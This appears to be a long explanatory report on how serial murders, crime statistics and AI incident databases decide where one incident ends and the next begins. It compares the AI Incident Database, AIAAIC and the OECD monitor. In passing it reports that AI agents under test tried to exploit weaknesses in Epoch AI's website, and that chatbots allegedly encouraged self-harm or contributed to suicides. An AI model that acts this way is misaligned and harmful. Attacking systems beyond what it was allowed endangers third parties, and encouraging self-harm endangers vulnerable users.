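Yaksic and colleagues think that chance could have produced these groups. In their data, 76.6 per cent of intervals last at least fourteen days. If every killer drew intervals at random from that pool, someone with two killing dates would have a 76.6 per cent chance of looking slow, and someone with three would have a 58.7 per cent chance of looking slow both times. Averaged over all 1,012 killers, this predicts that 56.9 per cent would always be slow, or 25 of Schlesinger's 44, which matches the number observed. Yaksic and colleagues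 put the share who would always be fast at 15.7 per cent, or about seven people, though their formula and table of killing dates give about 11 per cent, or five. Schlesinger and colleagues found six. Consistently long or short intervals therefore don't, on their own, show that these killers are distinct types.

The calculation shows that the three groups are weak evidence for distinct types of killer, but the intervals in the larger study don't seem to follow the same distribution for every killer. Intervals of 32 days or less make up 28 per cent of all intervals among killers with two killing dates and 48 per cent among those with ten or more. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since a person can fit ten killings into a lifetime only if most of the gaps are fairly short.

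The pace of killing can also change during a series. Among 587 killers with at least three killing dates, the last interval was shorter than the first in 369 cases and longer in 204. The mean fell from 840 days for the first interval to 469 for the last. A fixed threshold would therefore tend to split the early killings in a series and merge the later ones. A smaller study by White, in *Serial Homicide Cases*, found no significant shortening among 40 offenders, although the shortening was significant when she left out one killer.

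The interval data also bear on whether killers cool off at all. Simkin and Roychowdhury found that Chikatilo's chance of killing was well above his average soon after a murder and well below it after a long pause. If he had needed time to recover, a new killing should have been unlikely soon after the last one. The larger sample has the same pattern. About 3.9 per cent of the intervals ended after a single day, but those that had already lasted 32 days had only about a 0.5 per cent chance of ending on each day of the next month. The pattern in the larger sample could also come from mixing killers who are always fast with others who are always slow, since the fast ones would account for most of the short intervals.

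### What a smooth curve can hide

The study cannot rule out a break at less than a day, because the database has dates but no times and the researchers merged killings on the same date. That removes many of the clearest sprees. Yaksic and Aamodt describe an earlier comparison, by Salfati and colleagues, in which spree offenders most often killed all their victims in one day. Such offenders would not appear among the 1,012. The data would therefore not show a gap between killers who go straight on to the next victim and those who wait at least a night, even if one exists. The wide bins could also hide a narrow dip, though two groups should still stand out if one typically waited days and the other months.

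Two kinds of killer whose intervals overlap could also produce a smooth curve, just as the combined heights of men and women can form a single hump. Yaksic and colleagues suggest such a mixture for the 425 killers with exactly two killing dates, whose intervals did not fit the neuron model well. They divided these killers by hand, "guided by intuition", into 239 whose intervals roughly follow a power law with the predicted exponent and 186 with a constant chance of about one in 5,000 of killing on any given day. They note that a statistical method could make the division automatically, but they did not use one.

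The intervals for these 425 killers also come closest to showing a dip. There are 31 intervals of 257 to 512 days, 24 of 513 to 1,024 days and 49 of 1,025 to 2,048 days. The dip may be due to chance, and it disappears in the full sample. Even if it is real, it puts the break at roughly one and a half to three years, which is much too long to separate a spree from a series.

Undiscovered murders are another problem, because each one turns two shorter intervals into a long one. Lonnie Franklin Jr., whom newspapers called the Grim Sleeper, had no known victims between 1989 and 2002, and many people assumed he had killed during those years. Yaksic and colleagues reply that such a gap is rare but not anomalous. About 4 per cent of their intervals are longer than eleven years. But some of those intervals may also contain murders that nobody has linked to the killer, so they are weak evidence that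 Franklin's gap was real.

### Differences in behaviour

If timing doesn't separate the two groups, behaviour might. In the comparison by Salfati and colleagues, spree offenders killed an average of six people, usually with guns, and 73 per cent died before they could be arrested. The spree offenders in Yaksic and Aamodt's sample had an average of three victims, most often over a week, and most survived to be arrested. Guns were common in both samples and the typical age was 29, but the samples differed in many other ways. When Yaksic and a colleague added spree murders and cases of urban violence to a database of serial murders, the proportions of male victims, relatives and shootings rose, while strangers and strangulation became less common. This suggests that the spree cases differ in more than speed, though the urban violence could account for some of the change. Yaksic's later comparison,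 described above, found mostly similarities.

Killings could also be separated by what the offender does between them, but experts find this hard to apply. In *After a storm comes a calm*, Stefanska and Tehan (2021) gave 28 experts ten invented accounts of a person who commits two sexual murders and asked whether an emotional cooling-off period had occurred between the murders. At least 80 per cent of the experts agreed on only four accounts, and they split fifteen to thirteen on one. Their overall agreement was 0.294, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

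The experts did rely on similar kinds of evidence. When they thought the killer had cooled off, 38 per cent of their reasons concerned his mental state or routine, especially whether he had slept, and 24 per cent concerned the time that had passed. When they thought he had not, they most often pointed to continuing anger or sexual arousal. Stefanska and Tehan suggest using sleep as an observable sign of cooling off, to avoid guessing at the killer's feelings. A rule based on sleep would often put the boundary at a single night, and testing it would require the times of the killings as well as their dates.

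## How crime statistics decide where one incident ends

The categories of mass, spree and serial murder classify offenders. Police forces and statistics agencies also have to decide where one crime ends and the next begins, but their purpose is to produce totals, which requires thousands of officers, coders or interviewers to apply the same rule. Most of their rules use time and place, and none mentions cooling off. Victim surveys also limit how many similar crimes one person can add to the total.

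### Same time, same place, same offenders

The FBI collects crime figures from police agencies across the United States through its National Incident-Based Reporting System. The FBI defines an incident as one or more offences that the same offender, or a group acting in concert, commits at the same time and place. Offenders act in concert if each of them commits or helps to commit every offence, even if some who help don't agree to the offence.

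The FBI illustrates this with two robberies in bars. In the first, one robber begins to rape a woman and his partner tells him to stop. But the partner is holding a gun, which keeps others from helping the victim, so the police should record one incident containing a robbery and a rape. In the second, one of the robbers finds a woman in the toilets and rapes her without his partner's knowledge. The partner had no part in the rape, so the police should record two incidents, even though both crimes happened during one visit to the same bar.

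Police treat offences as happening at the same time and place if the gaps between them are insignificant, but the FBI gives no limit in minutes or metres. Normally the offences must happen in an unbroken period and at the same or adjoining locations. Crimes that by their nature continue at different times and places are an exception, and count as one incident if the police consider them a single criminal transaction. In the FBI's example, a programmer manipulates a bank's computer for eighteen months and embezzles $70,000. This is one incident because the same person kept stealing from the same victim, however long the pauses between thefts.

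The rule therefore relies heavily on individual officers' judgement, much like the profilers' test of whether one killing runs into the next. Inconsistent judgements do less damage here, however, because the police also count offences within each incident, with one offence per victim for crimes against people. If a man attacks and injures five people in a shop and the car park outside, one officer might record a single incident and another might record two, but both will record five assaults. The offence count is less helpful for property crimes. The police count one offence for each distinct operation, so the embezzlement appears as one offence, and the total doesn't show whether the programmer stole twice or two hundred times.

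### Breaks in time or place

The Global Terrorism Database, which the research centre START runs at the University of Maryland, splits events more readily. START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) counts attacks as a single incident only if they are continuous in both time and place. Four truck bombs that explode almost simultaneously in different parts of a city are four incidents. If terrorists bomb a building and then shoot at police working there the next day, that is two incidents. But if militants shoot five guards at the entrance to a refinery and then blow up the refinery, that is one incident.

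The equivalent gap rule has a τ close to zero, and a change of place also starts a new incident. An incident can last any length of time. When hijackers divert a plane to Senegal and shoot two policemen at the airport, the shooting is part of the same incident because the hijacking is still in progress. Coders mark any incident longer than 24 hours as extended and date it by the day it began.

Splitting events this finely could hide that one group planned all four truck bombs, so the coders mark each attack as part of a multiple incident and list the identification numbers of the others. Researchers who want to count coordinated operations can then count the four as one. This is easier than separating attacks that have already been merged, but the links are systematically available only for incidents after 1997.

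News reports sometimes give one casualty figure for several attacks, so analysts who count the attacks separately have to divide the victims among them. Earlier versions of the database divided them equally, which could leave an attack with a fraction of a victim. The analysts now use whole numbers and their best judgement. The total is no less reliable than before, but the figure for each attack looks more precise than the evidence justifies.

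When reports of a complex event mention neither a time lag nor exact locations, START counts a single incident. Two similar campaigns can therefore produce different totals if journalists described one in more detail. START's *Data Collection Methodology* also warns that changes in how researchers gathered the data partly explain differences in the number of attacks before and after the start of 1998, April 2008 and the start of 2012. Those changes mainly affected which attacks the researchers found, so a fixed rule for separating incidents doesn't make totals from different years comparable.

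### A 24-hour window

A database of mass killings in the United States, run by the Associated Press, USA Today and Northeastern University, uses a fixed time window instead. It covers every case since 2006 in which four or more victims died within 24 hours, regardless of weapon or location. Northeastern University counts 612 mass killings and 3,152 victims by the end of 2024. USA Today's *Mass killings database every event since 2006* (2026) gives the same 24-hour rule.

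This is a span rule with a limit of one day. Because it ignores location, it includes killers who move from place to place. In *Mass Murder in America*, Fox and Levin (2021) found that 5.6 per cent of the 448 mass killings in the database between 2006 and 2020, or about 25, took place at multiple locations. START's rule would split most of these into separate incidents, some with fewer than four deaths.

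Because the database requires at least four victims within the window, the window can determine whether a case appears at all. Someone who kills three people on Monday and three on Wednesday is left out, even though someone who kills four on Monday is included. Without the minimum, the window would affect only whether the six killings counted as one incident or two.

The database's rule for sprees partly solves this problem. The definition of a mass killing in Associated Press/USA Today's *Database of mass killings and shootings in the US* is meant to be distinct from a killing spree, but when a spree includes a mass killing, the researchers count every victim who died within seven days of it. If a man kills four people in one day, a fifth person five days later and a sixth nine days later, the entry has five victims. The case qualifies for an entry because the first four killings happened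 within 24 hours, and the fifth death is included because it fell within the seven-day window. A longer window would be a poor test of whether a mass killing had happened, but it makes sense for recording what else the killer did.

Which harm is counted can affect a total far more than where one incident is taken to end. In 2022, the joint database recorded 42 mass killings, 36 of them involving firearms, while the Gun Violence Archive recorded 647 mass shootings, about 18 times the number of mass killings with firearms. The archive requires four people to be shot but not necessarily killed, and Fox and Levin calculate that only 7 per cent of its cases have four or more deaths. The boundary between incidents matters less here because only 5.6 per cent of mass killings have multiple locations.

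### Victims who cannot separate the events

Police records and news reports usually begin with an event that somebody noticed and described. Surveys of victims also pick up repeated harm that never reached the police, the closest match in criminology to repeated harm from an AI system. A person may suffer similar harm from the same source many times and be unable to say where one occasion ended and the next began.

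The US Bureau of Justice Statistics runs the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks people aged 12 and over about crimes against them in the previous six months. Counting crimes assumes that each has an identifiable beginning and end, as Lauritsen, Owens and colleagues (2012) point out in *Methods for Counting High-Frequency Repeat Victimizations in the National Crime Victimization Survey*. For a woman with a violent partner, or a child bullied by classmates all year, crime may be closer to a continuous condition.

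The survey records a "series" when a person reports six or more similar crimes in the six months and cannot recall or describe each one in detail. The interviewer asks how many times it happened and takes full details of only the most recent occasion. The interviewer also asks whether the crimes happened in the same place, whether the same people committed them, and whether the trouble is still going on. In an earlier version of the survey, the minimum was three crimes. The Bureau raised it to six after re-interviewing victims and finding that most could describe each crime when there were fewer than six.

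The victim's memory therefore determines whether repeated crimes count as separate incidents. If two people each suffer eight assaults, and only one can describe all eight, that person's assaults count as eight incidents and the other's as a series, even if the gaps between assaults are the same.

Before 2012, the Bureau usually left series out of its annual crime estimates. It doubted that victims knew the exact number of crimes, that every crime fell within the six months, and that the latest crime was typical of the others. The doubts were reasonable, but leaving series out meant that a victim of five assaults added five to the total while a victim of a series of fifty added nothing.

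Lauritsen and colleagues found that the answers clustered around certain numbers, which suggests that many victims were estimating. But victims tended to give similar numbers when interviewers asked a second time. That consistency makes the numbers more useful than a zero, though it doesn't prove they were right. The Bureau decided to accept the victim's estimate, capped at ten crimes per series.

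Lauritsen and colleagues found that including series led to "rather large increases" in the level of violence, but trends were generally similar with or without them. The shares of violent crimes that involved a weapon, caused an injury or came to police attention changed little. The shares committed by strangers and by intimate partners changed more, probably because violent series consist mainly of violence at home, at school and at work. An earlier study, *Understanding the Role of Repeat Victims*, also found that repeat victims could significantly change both the amount of measured violence and its distribution.

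### The cap in England and Wales

In its Crime Survey, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks people in England and Wales about crimes in the previous twelve months and distinguishes a series from other repeated crimes. The Royal Statistical Society's *Social Statistics Section meeting* page describes a series as two or more crimes of the same type in similar circumstances, possibly by the same offenders, such as two assaults by members of one gang at the same pub. Four unrelated assaults on one person would be repeat victimisation but not a series.

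For many years, the survey counted no more than five crimes in a series. The sociologist Sylvia Walby and colleagues objected that this cap left out a larger share of the violence against women than of the violence against men. Partners and relatives are more likely than strangers to attack the same person repeatedly, and women suffer more of this repeated violence. Because the error goes in the same direction every year, interviewing more people would not correct it.

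The encyclopedia article *Crime Survey for England and Wales* cites two estimates of how much the cap lowered the count. The first put domestic violence 140 per cent higher without the cap, which means the cap had left out about 58 per cent of it. The second, from 2015, found that removing the cap raised the count of domestic violence against women by as much as 70 per cent, so the cap had left out up to 41 per cent.

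In 2016, the ONS commissioned an independent review and consulted the survey's users. It then agreed that removing the cap of five was essential for many users, and described the old method as "arbitrarily capping repeat incidents at 5". In January 2019 it switched to a cap at the 98th percentile for each type of crime, which is the number of reported incidents that 98 per cent of that crime's victims do not exceed. If that number is twelve, someone who reports thirty incidents counts as having twelve.

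The change recovered some of the missing violence. The encyclopedia article reports that it raised estimates by between 6.4 and 31.6 per cent, depending on the type of violence. According to the Royal Statistical Society's page, the long fall in crime since 1995 remained, but violence trends became more volatile, which the old cap had been there to prevent.

It did not remove the bias. Police Professional's *Government statistics significantly underestimate VAWG, study finds* describes a later study in the British Journal of Criminology, which used nineteen years of the survey's data and found that the current cap reduces measured serious domestic violence by 59 per cent for women and 5 per cent for men. If women and men reported 100 such crimes each, the published count would be 41 for women and 95 for men, and men would appear to have suffered more than twice as many.

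### Forty assaults in a year

An invented example shows the effect of each rule. A woman's partner assaults her forty times in a year, twenty times in each half, and she cannot describe the assaults separately. A survey interviews her and also twenty people in the same town who each report one assault. The table assumes that the 98th percentile for the whole survey is twelve, and that the US survey interviews her twice, once for each half of the year.

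| Counting rule | Assaults counted for her | Total for the town | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series left out (usual US practice before 2012) | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| Series counted once | 1 | 21 | 5% |
| Cap of five (England and Wales before 2019) | 5 | 25 | 20% |
| Cap at the 98th percentile, here twelve | 12 | 32 | 38% |
| Cap of ten per six-month series (current US rule) | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| Counted in full | 40 | 60 | 67% |

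The last column illustrates the case against caps. She suffered two-thirds of the assaults in the town, but her share under the old English rule is a fifth. A council that used those figures to divide money between street policing and help for people with violent partners would spend far too little on that help.

The same column illustrates the case for caps. If next year's sample includes twenty people with one assault each and nobody like her, the full count drops by two-thirds, from 60 assaults to 20, even if violence in the town hasn't changed. Under the cap of five, it drops by a fifth. National surveys interview many more people, but each respondent also represents many people who weren't interviewed, so a few extreme answers can still produce a false rise or fall.

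Elkin (2019), who headed the ONS's crime statistics, defends the 98th-percentile cap in *Continuing improvements to crime statistics* as the office's balance between including more of the crimes people report and keeping a series that can identify changing patterns. That is a good reason to limit the influence of extreme answers on a yearly trend, but a weaker reason to use the capped figure to estimate how much violence there is or how it divides between women and men.

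*Consultation on high frequency repeat victims in the Crime Survey*, a response to the proposed change, argued that a cap biases the estimates wherever statisticians set it. It recommended counting every reported crime and publishing three-year rolling averages to control the volatility. In the invented town, a single year of 60 assaults between years of 20 would raise the average to about 33 for three years. All forty of the woman's assaults would still count. But a real surge in violence would also appear at a third of its size in the first year, making the average less useful as an early warning.

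Counting victims instead of crimes would avoid extreme answers, since the woman would count as one victim however often her partner attacked her. But it would hide how much more often some people are attacked than others. In the BBC's *One in eight women assaulted, abused or stalked, ONS says*, Sarah Davidge, head of research at a charity, makes this objection to official figures on how many people experience abuse. She argues that women are more often repeat victims, so counting each person once can understate the difference between the sexes.

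For AI failures, the effect of a cap would depend on how the harm is spread across victims. A limit of five or ten per victim would change nothing in the pharmacy example, because the faulty advice harmed each of the twenty-three children once. But it could leave most of the harm uncounted if a chatbot encouraged one user to self-harm in hundreds of conversations.

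## How editors of AI incident databases separate one incident from many

Editors of the AI Incident Database decide where an incident ends by asking what happened, which system played a part and how it caused the harm. They use neither a time window nor a cap, and they work from public documents, as START's coders do. Atherton and McGregor set out the current rules in the second version of the editors' guide, dated 1 October 2026. They call the rules defaults, and an editor can depart from one if following it would make a record less accurate or less fair to the evidence.

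### From submission to record

Suppose a reader sends in a local news story about a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance. The editor first saves the story as a report, with its title, author and publication date. The editor then checks that it describes a specific event, that the AI system affected the outcome, and that somebody suffered harm or nearly did. Finally, the editor searches the database for an existing record of the same event, using the company, the system, the place and any distinctive phrases.

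If a story describes an event already in the database, the editor attaches the story to that incident. If the event is new to the database, the editor opens a new incident with its own number. A story that describes a danger but no qualifying event becomes an issue or stays out of the database. An editor who can't tell whether two stories describe the same event is supposed to keep the report and ask for a review.

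Editors rarely open a new incident for a later document. If a regulator investigates the blocked ambulance, editors add the regulator's notice to the original record, as they do with lawsuits, recalls, apologies and stories that add victims or correct figures. This rule would keep the forty documents about the pharmacy from being counted as forty incidents. Under the same rule, an editor might treat news of the nine April overdoses as a story that adds victims and put them in the March record.

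Each incident has one main date. For an ongoing episode, editors use the day harm first occurred, or the date of a lawsuit or news story if they can't establish that day. A chart of incidents by date therefore shows a long episode only at its start. In November 2026, the front page of the AI Incident Database included incident 1824, a romance scam in Taiwan that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. The ring began creating dating profiles in 2022. If editors date the entry by the first known fraud, the chart will show the harm to all these people as a single point, without the time between frauds.

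### Variants and the checkpoint example

In 2022, when the database had just over 300 incidents, McGregor and colleagues were already worried about systems that repeatedly fail in the same way. They returned to their example of facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints and imagined someone reporting every time the system misidentified a Palestinian. Each new incident takes an editor's time and creates more work for the people who investigate and classify it. Editors would soon fall behind if they had to process every misidentification by hand, but if they recorded only the first, the database would be missing the others.

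Their solution was the variant, an incident that has the same causes as one already in the database, produces similar harms and involves the same AI system. Every misidentification at the checkpoints would be a variant of the first, because the system, its purpose, its technical faults, the harm and the affected population would all be the same.

The definition has no time limit. A misidentification ten years after the first would still be a variant if the system and the fault had not changed. One a minute after the first, at the next checkpoint, would not be a variant if a different company's system had made it. A rule based on time gaps would instead separate the misidentifications ten years apart and group those a minute apart.

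Each variant needs its own identifier so that researchers can cite it. McGregor and colleagues proposed the format NAMESPACE:INCIDENT#.VARIANT#, where the namespace is the organisation that assigns the number. If the first misidentification were incident 5000, its variant number 14 would be AIID:5000.14. An identifier without a variant number refers to the original incident, so older citations still work. The format also lets researchers choose whether to count variants, so a misidentification with 400 variants can count as one incident or as 401. START's links between coordinated attacks give researchers a similar choice.

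About a month later, in a post on the database's website, McGregor and colleagues gave a second reason for variants. They wanted to collect large sets of inputs that had led AI systems to cause harm, so that developcould use them in safety tests, and they planned to start with harmful text from generative models. This purpose is hard to combine with the first, because editors save time by recording little about each variant, while a test set needs the exact input and output every time.

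There is little public evidence that variants have solved the problem of repetition. Atherton and McGregor still define them and explain when to use them, but no published count of variants seems to exist. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries*, a list of the site's public views, includes pages for reporting delays, news outlets and word counts, but none for variants. The namespace has had little use either. McGregor expected companies and governments to run their own databases and share the data, but concedes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that this network "has not materialized in the way we hoped".

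Recent entries suggest that editors often give similar events separate numbers. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents that the database added from May to July 2026, numbered 1471 to 1618. Two of them resemble the checkpoint example. Police in Maryland allegedly relied on a facial recognition lead when they wrongly arrested a woman in 2021, and police in Florida reportedly arrested a man after a false match in 2024. Two others concern scammers who sent pet owners in Florida AI-generated images of their missing dogs and asked for money to pay a vet, once in January 2026 and once in April. The list would leave out variants filed under older incident numbers, so it doesn't prove that editors have stopped using variants.

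The current rules give editors good reasons to number such cases separately. If the AI system in either event is unknown, Atherton and McGregor advise linking the two as "related incidents", which doesn't imply a common cause. The titles of the two arrest entries don't name the facial recognition software, and those of the two dog entries don't name the image generator. Editors may also open a new incident for an event that qualifies as a variant if merging would obscure different actors, places, institutional responses or historical significance. Well-documented events are more likely to meet that test, so editors may count the same failure as more incidents when journalists cover each occurrence in detail.

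### Harms that don't fit neatly into one record

By 2024 the database had more than 750 incidents, and Paeth and colleagues described the kinds that gave editors the most trouble. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a single entry, number 101, although accusations of fraud left many families with severe financial burdens, many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned. A single entry connects the algorithm and the accusations to the resignation, which no one family's case would explain. But it leaves out each family's separate history, including when officials accused them and what happened afterwards. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge the case for treating each family's harm as its own incident, but they don't choose between the two approaches.

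Today's rules make it easier to date the start of the scandal, but not to measure its length. Editors can use the earliest documented decision against a family as the start date. The submission form doesn't ask for an end date, so an entry can stay open indefinitely without anyone having to decide whether the harm is over.

Influence campaigns are difficult for a different reason. The people running them keep changing the material and moving to new audiences. The database has one entry for Russian disinformation in Latin America and another for Russia's use of AI to weaken Western support for Ukraine, each covering many individual items. It also has an entry for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. A campaign entry shows that the items share an operator and purpose, and it includes items that would never have been reported on their own, but it loses each item's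 date, country and audience. Sometimes editors have no choice, because journalists have already merged the items into a larger story and left those details out.

Atherton and McGregor now let editors record a campaign and one of its parts separately. A campaign can be one incident if it is a bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. A single video from the campaign can also have its own record if its date, victim or consequences make it useful to find separately. Editors link the two records and are not supposed to create a record for every post. Keeping both records preserves more information than either would alone, but a researcher who adds up the incidents counts the video twice.

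Time plays a small part in these decisions. Atherton and McGregor include different "time periods" among the reasons for separating two campaigns, along with different operators, targets and chains of operation, but they don't say how far apart the periods must be. Other differences can matter more. Atherton's list has an entry dated 23 November 2025 for apparently AI-generated airport videos of Kosovo voters living abroad who supported the politician Albin Kurti, and another dated 4 December for similar videos of voters who opposed him. The entries are only eleven days apart, but their opposite messages suggest different objectives, and under the guide different objectives are enough to rule out a single campaign.

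The database records crashes involving driver-assistance systems both singly and in groups. Paeth and colleagues cite one entry for a Tesla that mistook the Moon for a yellow traffic light and another for a Tesla that braked suddenly in a tunnel and caused a pile-up. A third entry covers a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. The grouped entry shows the pattern that worried the regulator and includes crashes for which editors may have had too little information to write separate records, but it omits the date, place and mechanism of each crash. Each entry counts as one incident, so the mistake about the Moon counts as much as more than a dozen fatal accidents.

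Newer entries for Waymo's robotaxis also vary in scope. One covers several cars that entered closed construction zones on freeways in Arizona and California. Separate entries cover a car that obstructed an ambulance in Austin in March 2026 and another that drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio in April. The editors seem to have divided these events by type of failure rather than location, since they combined events from two states but separated the two in Texas.

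Some harms have no individual events to separate. Incident 348 records a finding that YouTube recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result of the 2020 US election. It is unclear whether any one viewer was harmed, but Paeth and colleagues treat the polarisation of political debate as a possible harm to society. The entry preserves evidence of an effect that no single viewer's experience could have shown, but researchers cannot use it to count harm events or measure the time between them.

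Editors appear to have become stricter about counting these aggregate harms as incidents. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues reported that the database indexed them as incidents. Atherton and McGregor now tell editors to file a study as an issue if it reports a statistical pattern without identifying particular cases. Editors might therefore file a study like the one behind incident 348 as an issue today. They apply the current guide to new and actively revised records but do not automatically review old ones, so differences between older and newer totals may partly reflect a change in the rules.

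### Incidents and controversies in the AIAAIC Repository

The AIAAIC Repository is another public collection that volunteers help to maintain. Paeth and colleagues note that it draws on similar public reports but uses different methods. AIAAIC says it covers "incidents and controversies" related to AI, algorithms and automation. This is broader than the AI Incident Database because it includes automated systems that might not count as AI, and controversies, which need not be specific events.

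That second difference would make some hard cases easier. The Dutch scandal was plainly a controversy, whenever it began, and so was the use of facial recognition at checkpoints, even before anyone had documented a misidentification. But "controversy" is even less precise than "incident" about where one entry should end. People can argue about a product for years, over several failures, and an editor could count that as one controversy or several.

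The repository has also recorded dates in less detail. In 2022 it gave only the year of an event, while one of the classification schemes for the AI Incident Database had fields for start and end dates. Researchers can't apply a thirty-day gap rule to years alone, so they would have to go back to the original news stories, and might have to divide some entries first.

*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) argues more generally that several problems limit the effectiveness of both collections, and that people who document AI incidents in critical infrastructure lack a standard approach. A common set of fields would make entries easier to compare, but the totals would be comparable only if the two groups of editors also agreed on how much to put in each entry.

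### Same cause, similar harm, same system

The three conditions for a variant don't depend on pauses, but they require editors to know much more than the dates.

The cause is often the hardest part to establish. Aviation has specialists for this, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says the US National Transportation Safety Board bases its public records on extensive investigations. Editors of AI incident databases mostly have news stories and legal allegations. Companies know more, but McGregor argues that they have a strong reason not to write it down, because people who sue them may be able to obtain the record and use it in court. One classification scheme for the AI Incident Database, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, deals with this uncertainty by marking each technical cause as known or potential. By 2024, annotators had applied it to 188 incidents, about a quarter of the database.

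The 2022 definition required the "same" causes, but Atherton and McGregor ask for "substantially similar" ones. The looser wording is more realistic, since editors can rarely prove that two failures had exactly the same cause. It also gives two editors with identical evidence more room to disagree.

Deliberate misuse is also hard to count, because the AI system may have worked as its makers intended. If two unconnected criminals use the same voice-cloning product to defraud two families, an editor who looks for a technical cause might call the second fraud a variant of the first, while an editor who sees the criminal's decision as the cause would open a new incident. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a set of slides for a US government workshop, McGregor (2026) warns that misuse is "approaching an infinity", so this choice could greatly affect future totals.

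Whether two failures involve the same system depends on what counts as a system. Products can change substantially while keeping their names, and Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically identical to one with the same name in 2026. If every update creates a new system, failures before and after an update can't be variants, even when the same fault causes them. If a shared brand name is enough, failures of two very different models can count as involving the same system.

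Under the current guide, editors could defend three ways of counting the April overdoses involving the pharmacy's assistant. Because the company installed a repair between the March and April overdoses, a strict editor could say that the April system was a different one and open a second incident. An editor who regards it as the same assistant with the same fault could file the April overdoses as variants. A third could treat the people harmed in April as more victims of the original incident, as the rule about later reports seems to allow. None of these editors would need to mention the fifty-four days without harm.

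Editors can sometimes avoid the question by treating several events as one episode. In late October 2026, AI agents that the company Trajectory Labs was testing interacted three times with the staff and website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Some of the agents attempted to exploit weaknesses in the website. Epoch didn't name the models because it hadn't verified which ones were involved, so an editor could not have established that the same system caused all three events. The database records all three as incident 1828. This grouping is sensible, but it rests on the common operator and target rather than on the conditions for a variant.

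Editors also have to judge whether harms are similar. At a checkpoint, one misidentification might delay a person for ten minutes and another might lead to an arrest. An editor who looks at the type of error would call these harms similar, while one who looks at the consequences would not. The same difficulty arises with chatbots. Atherton lists three entries in which people allegedly used ChatGPT before acts of violence in 2025: a mass shooting at a Florida university, a stabbing at a Finnish school and an attempted stabbing at an Israeli police station. The entries involve the same product and broadly similar harms, but their separate numbers let readers find each attack and follow each country's response.

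Sometimes the system condition gives a clear answer. In March 2026, a delivery robot made by Serve Robotics crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago, and two days later a robot from another company, Coco, crashed into a bus shelter there. A rule based on time and place might merge the two crashes. Because the robots came from different companies, the second crash was not a variant of the first, and each has its own entry. An engineer at either company would probably want separate entries, though a city official worried about robots hitting bus shelters might prefer to see the crashes together.

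### Whether editors agree with one another

No published study seems to measure how often two editors would divide the same reports into the same incidents. The existing checks apply after someone has decided which reports belong to which incident. In one classification scheme, developed by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), two people classify every incident independently before others review their work, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*. The two classifiers record details such as the type of harm and who suffered it. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the differences between annotators but did not remove them, partly because annotators had different cultural and personal experiences.

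Those differences suggest that editors would also disagree about boundaries, but they don't show how often. Two annotators can disagree about whether a harm was tangible and still count it as one incident. They can also give identical labels to an entry that a third person would have split in two. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) has the same limitation, because it uses language models to classify incidents that the database's editors have already separated.

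Deciding where one incident ends and another begins seems to take some argument. McGregor's slides describe the database's first 6,173 reports as "6,173 debates", and editors are supposed to refer unclear cases for review. A review can produce a consistent answer, but the published record shows only the result and perhaps a short note, not how many people would have decided otherwise.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give several editors the same reports, have each editor sort them into incidents independently, and compare the results, much as Stefanska and Tehan did when they gave 28 experts the same accounts of murders. But the database may have few people available to take part. McGregor's slides list one person, Atherton, as the editing team, so consistency among recent entries might show only that one person made most of the decisions.

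## How software groups news reports into AI incidents, and how far the counts differ

The AI Incident Database adds about fifty incidents a month, few enough for an editor to sort by hand. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor covers far more news and uses software to sort it. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two in 2026, the database had 1,460 incidents, while the monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

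Much of that gap comes from how each collection gets its stories. The database relies on people to submit them, and 123 named contributors had provided most of its submissions. The monitor draws on Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. The totals also depend on how each collection decides whether two articles are about the same thing.

### From news articles to OECD entries

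Event Registry first groups articles about the same happening into clusters it calls events. The OECD's software retrieves the events tagged with AI topics such as facial recognition or self-driving cars, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the label that most of its articles received. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a danger.

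The software then checks whether the monitor already has the event. It converts each event's summary into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It finds the ten existing events whose embeddings are closest to the new one's, and a language model judges whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, the software creates a new entry. The OECD's methodology page gives the number of new entries per day as around ten in one passage and thirty in another.

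The monitor's date window applies to articles, not harms. For four days after an event, the software adds new articles to it. The OECD chose this period to cover the peak of media attention, and warns that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". The comparison with the ten closest events could in principle match a late article to the right event, but judging by the warning, it often doesn't.

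This is closer to the span rules for murder than to the gap rules, because the four days run from the original event, not from the latest article. If a newspaper reports the pharmacy's fourteen March overdoses on 5 March and a parent sues in June, the monitor could have two entries for them, the second prompted by the court filing. If the newspaper had instead reported each child's illness in a separate article that week, the software would probably have put all fourteen in one entry.

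Mengesha and colleagues expect the window to have a real effect on the monitor's totals, because articles about an incident often appear months or years later. They still consider the totals a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much harm never reaches the news. That is a fair argument about how much harm AI systems cause, but it doesn't help much in counting the separate incidents the news described.

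Entries dated only a day apart can overlap. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* (2025), from 10 November, covers lawsuits and reports about several chatbots, including ChatGPT and Character.AI. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025), from the next day, covers seven lawsuits in California. Both concern claims that ChatGPT contributed to suicides, so they may cover some of the same deaths. The four-day window can't explain why they are separate. Perhaps the model separated them because one is about several products and the other about a single company. Each is a composite narrative that the monitor counts as one entry.

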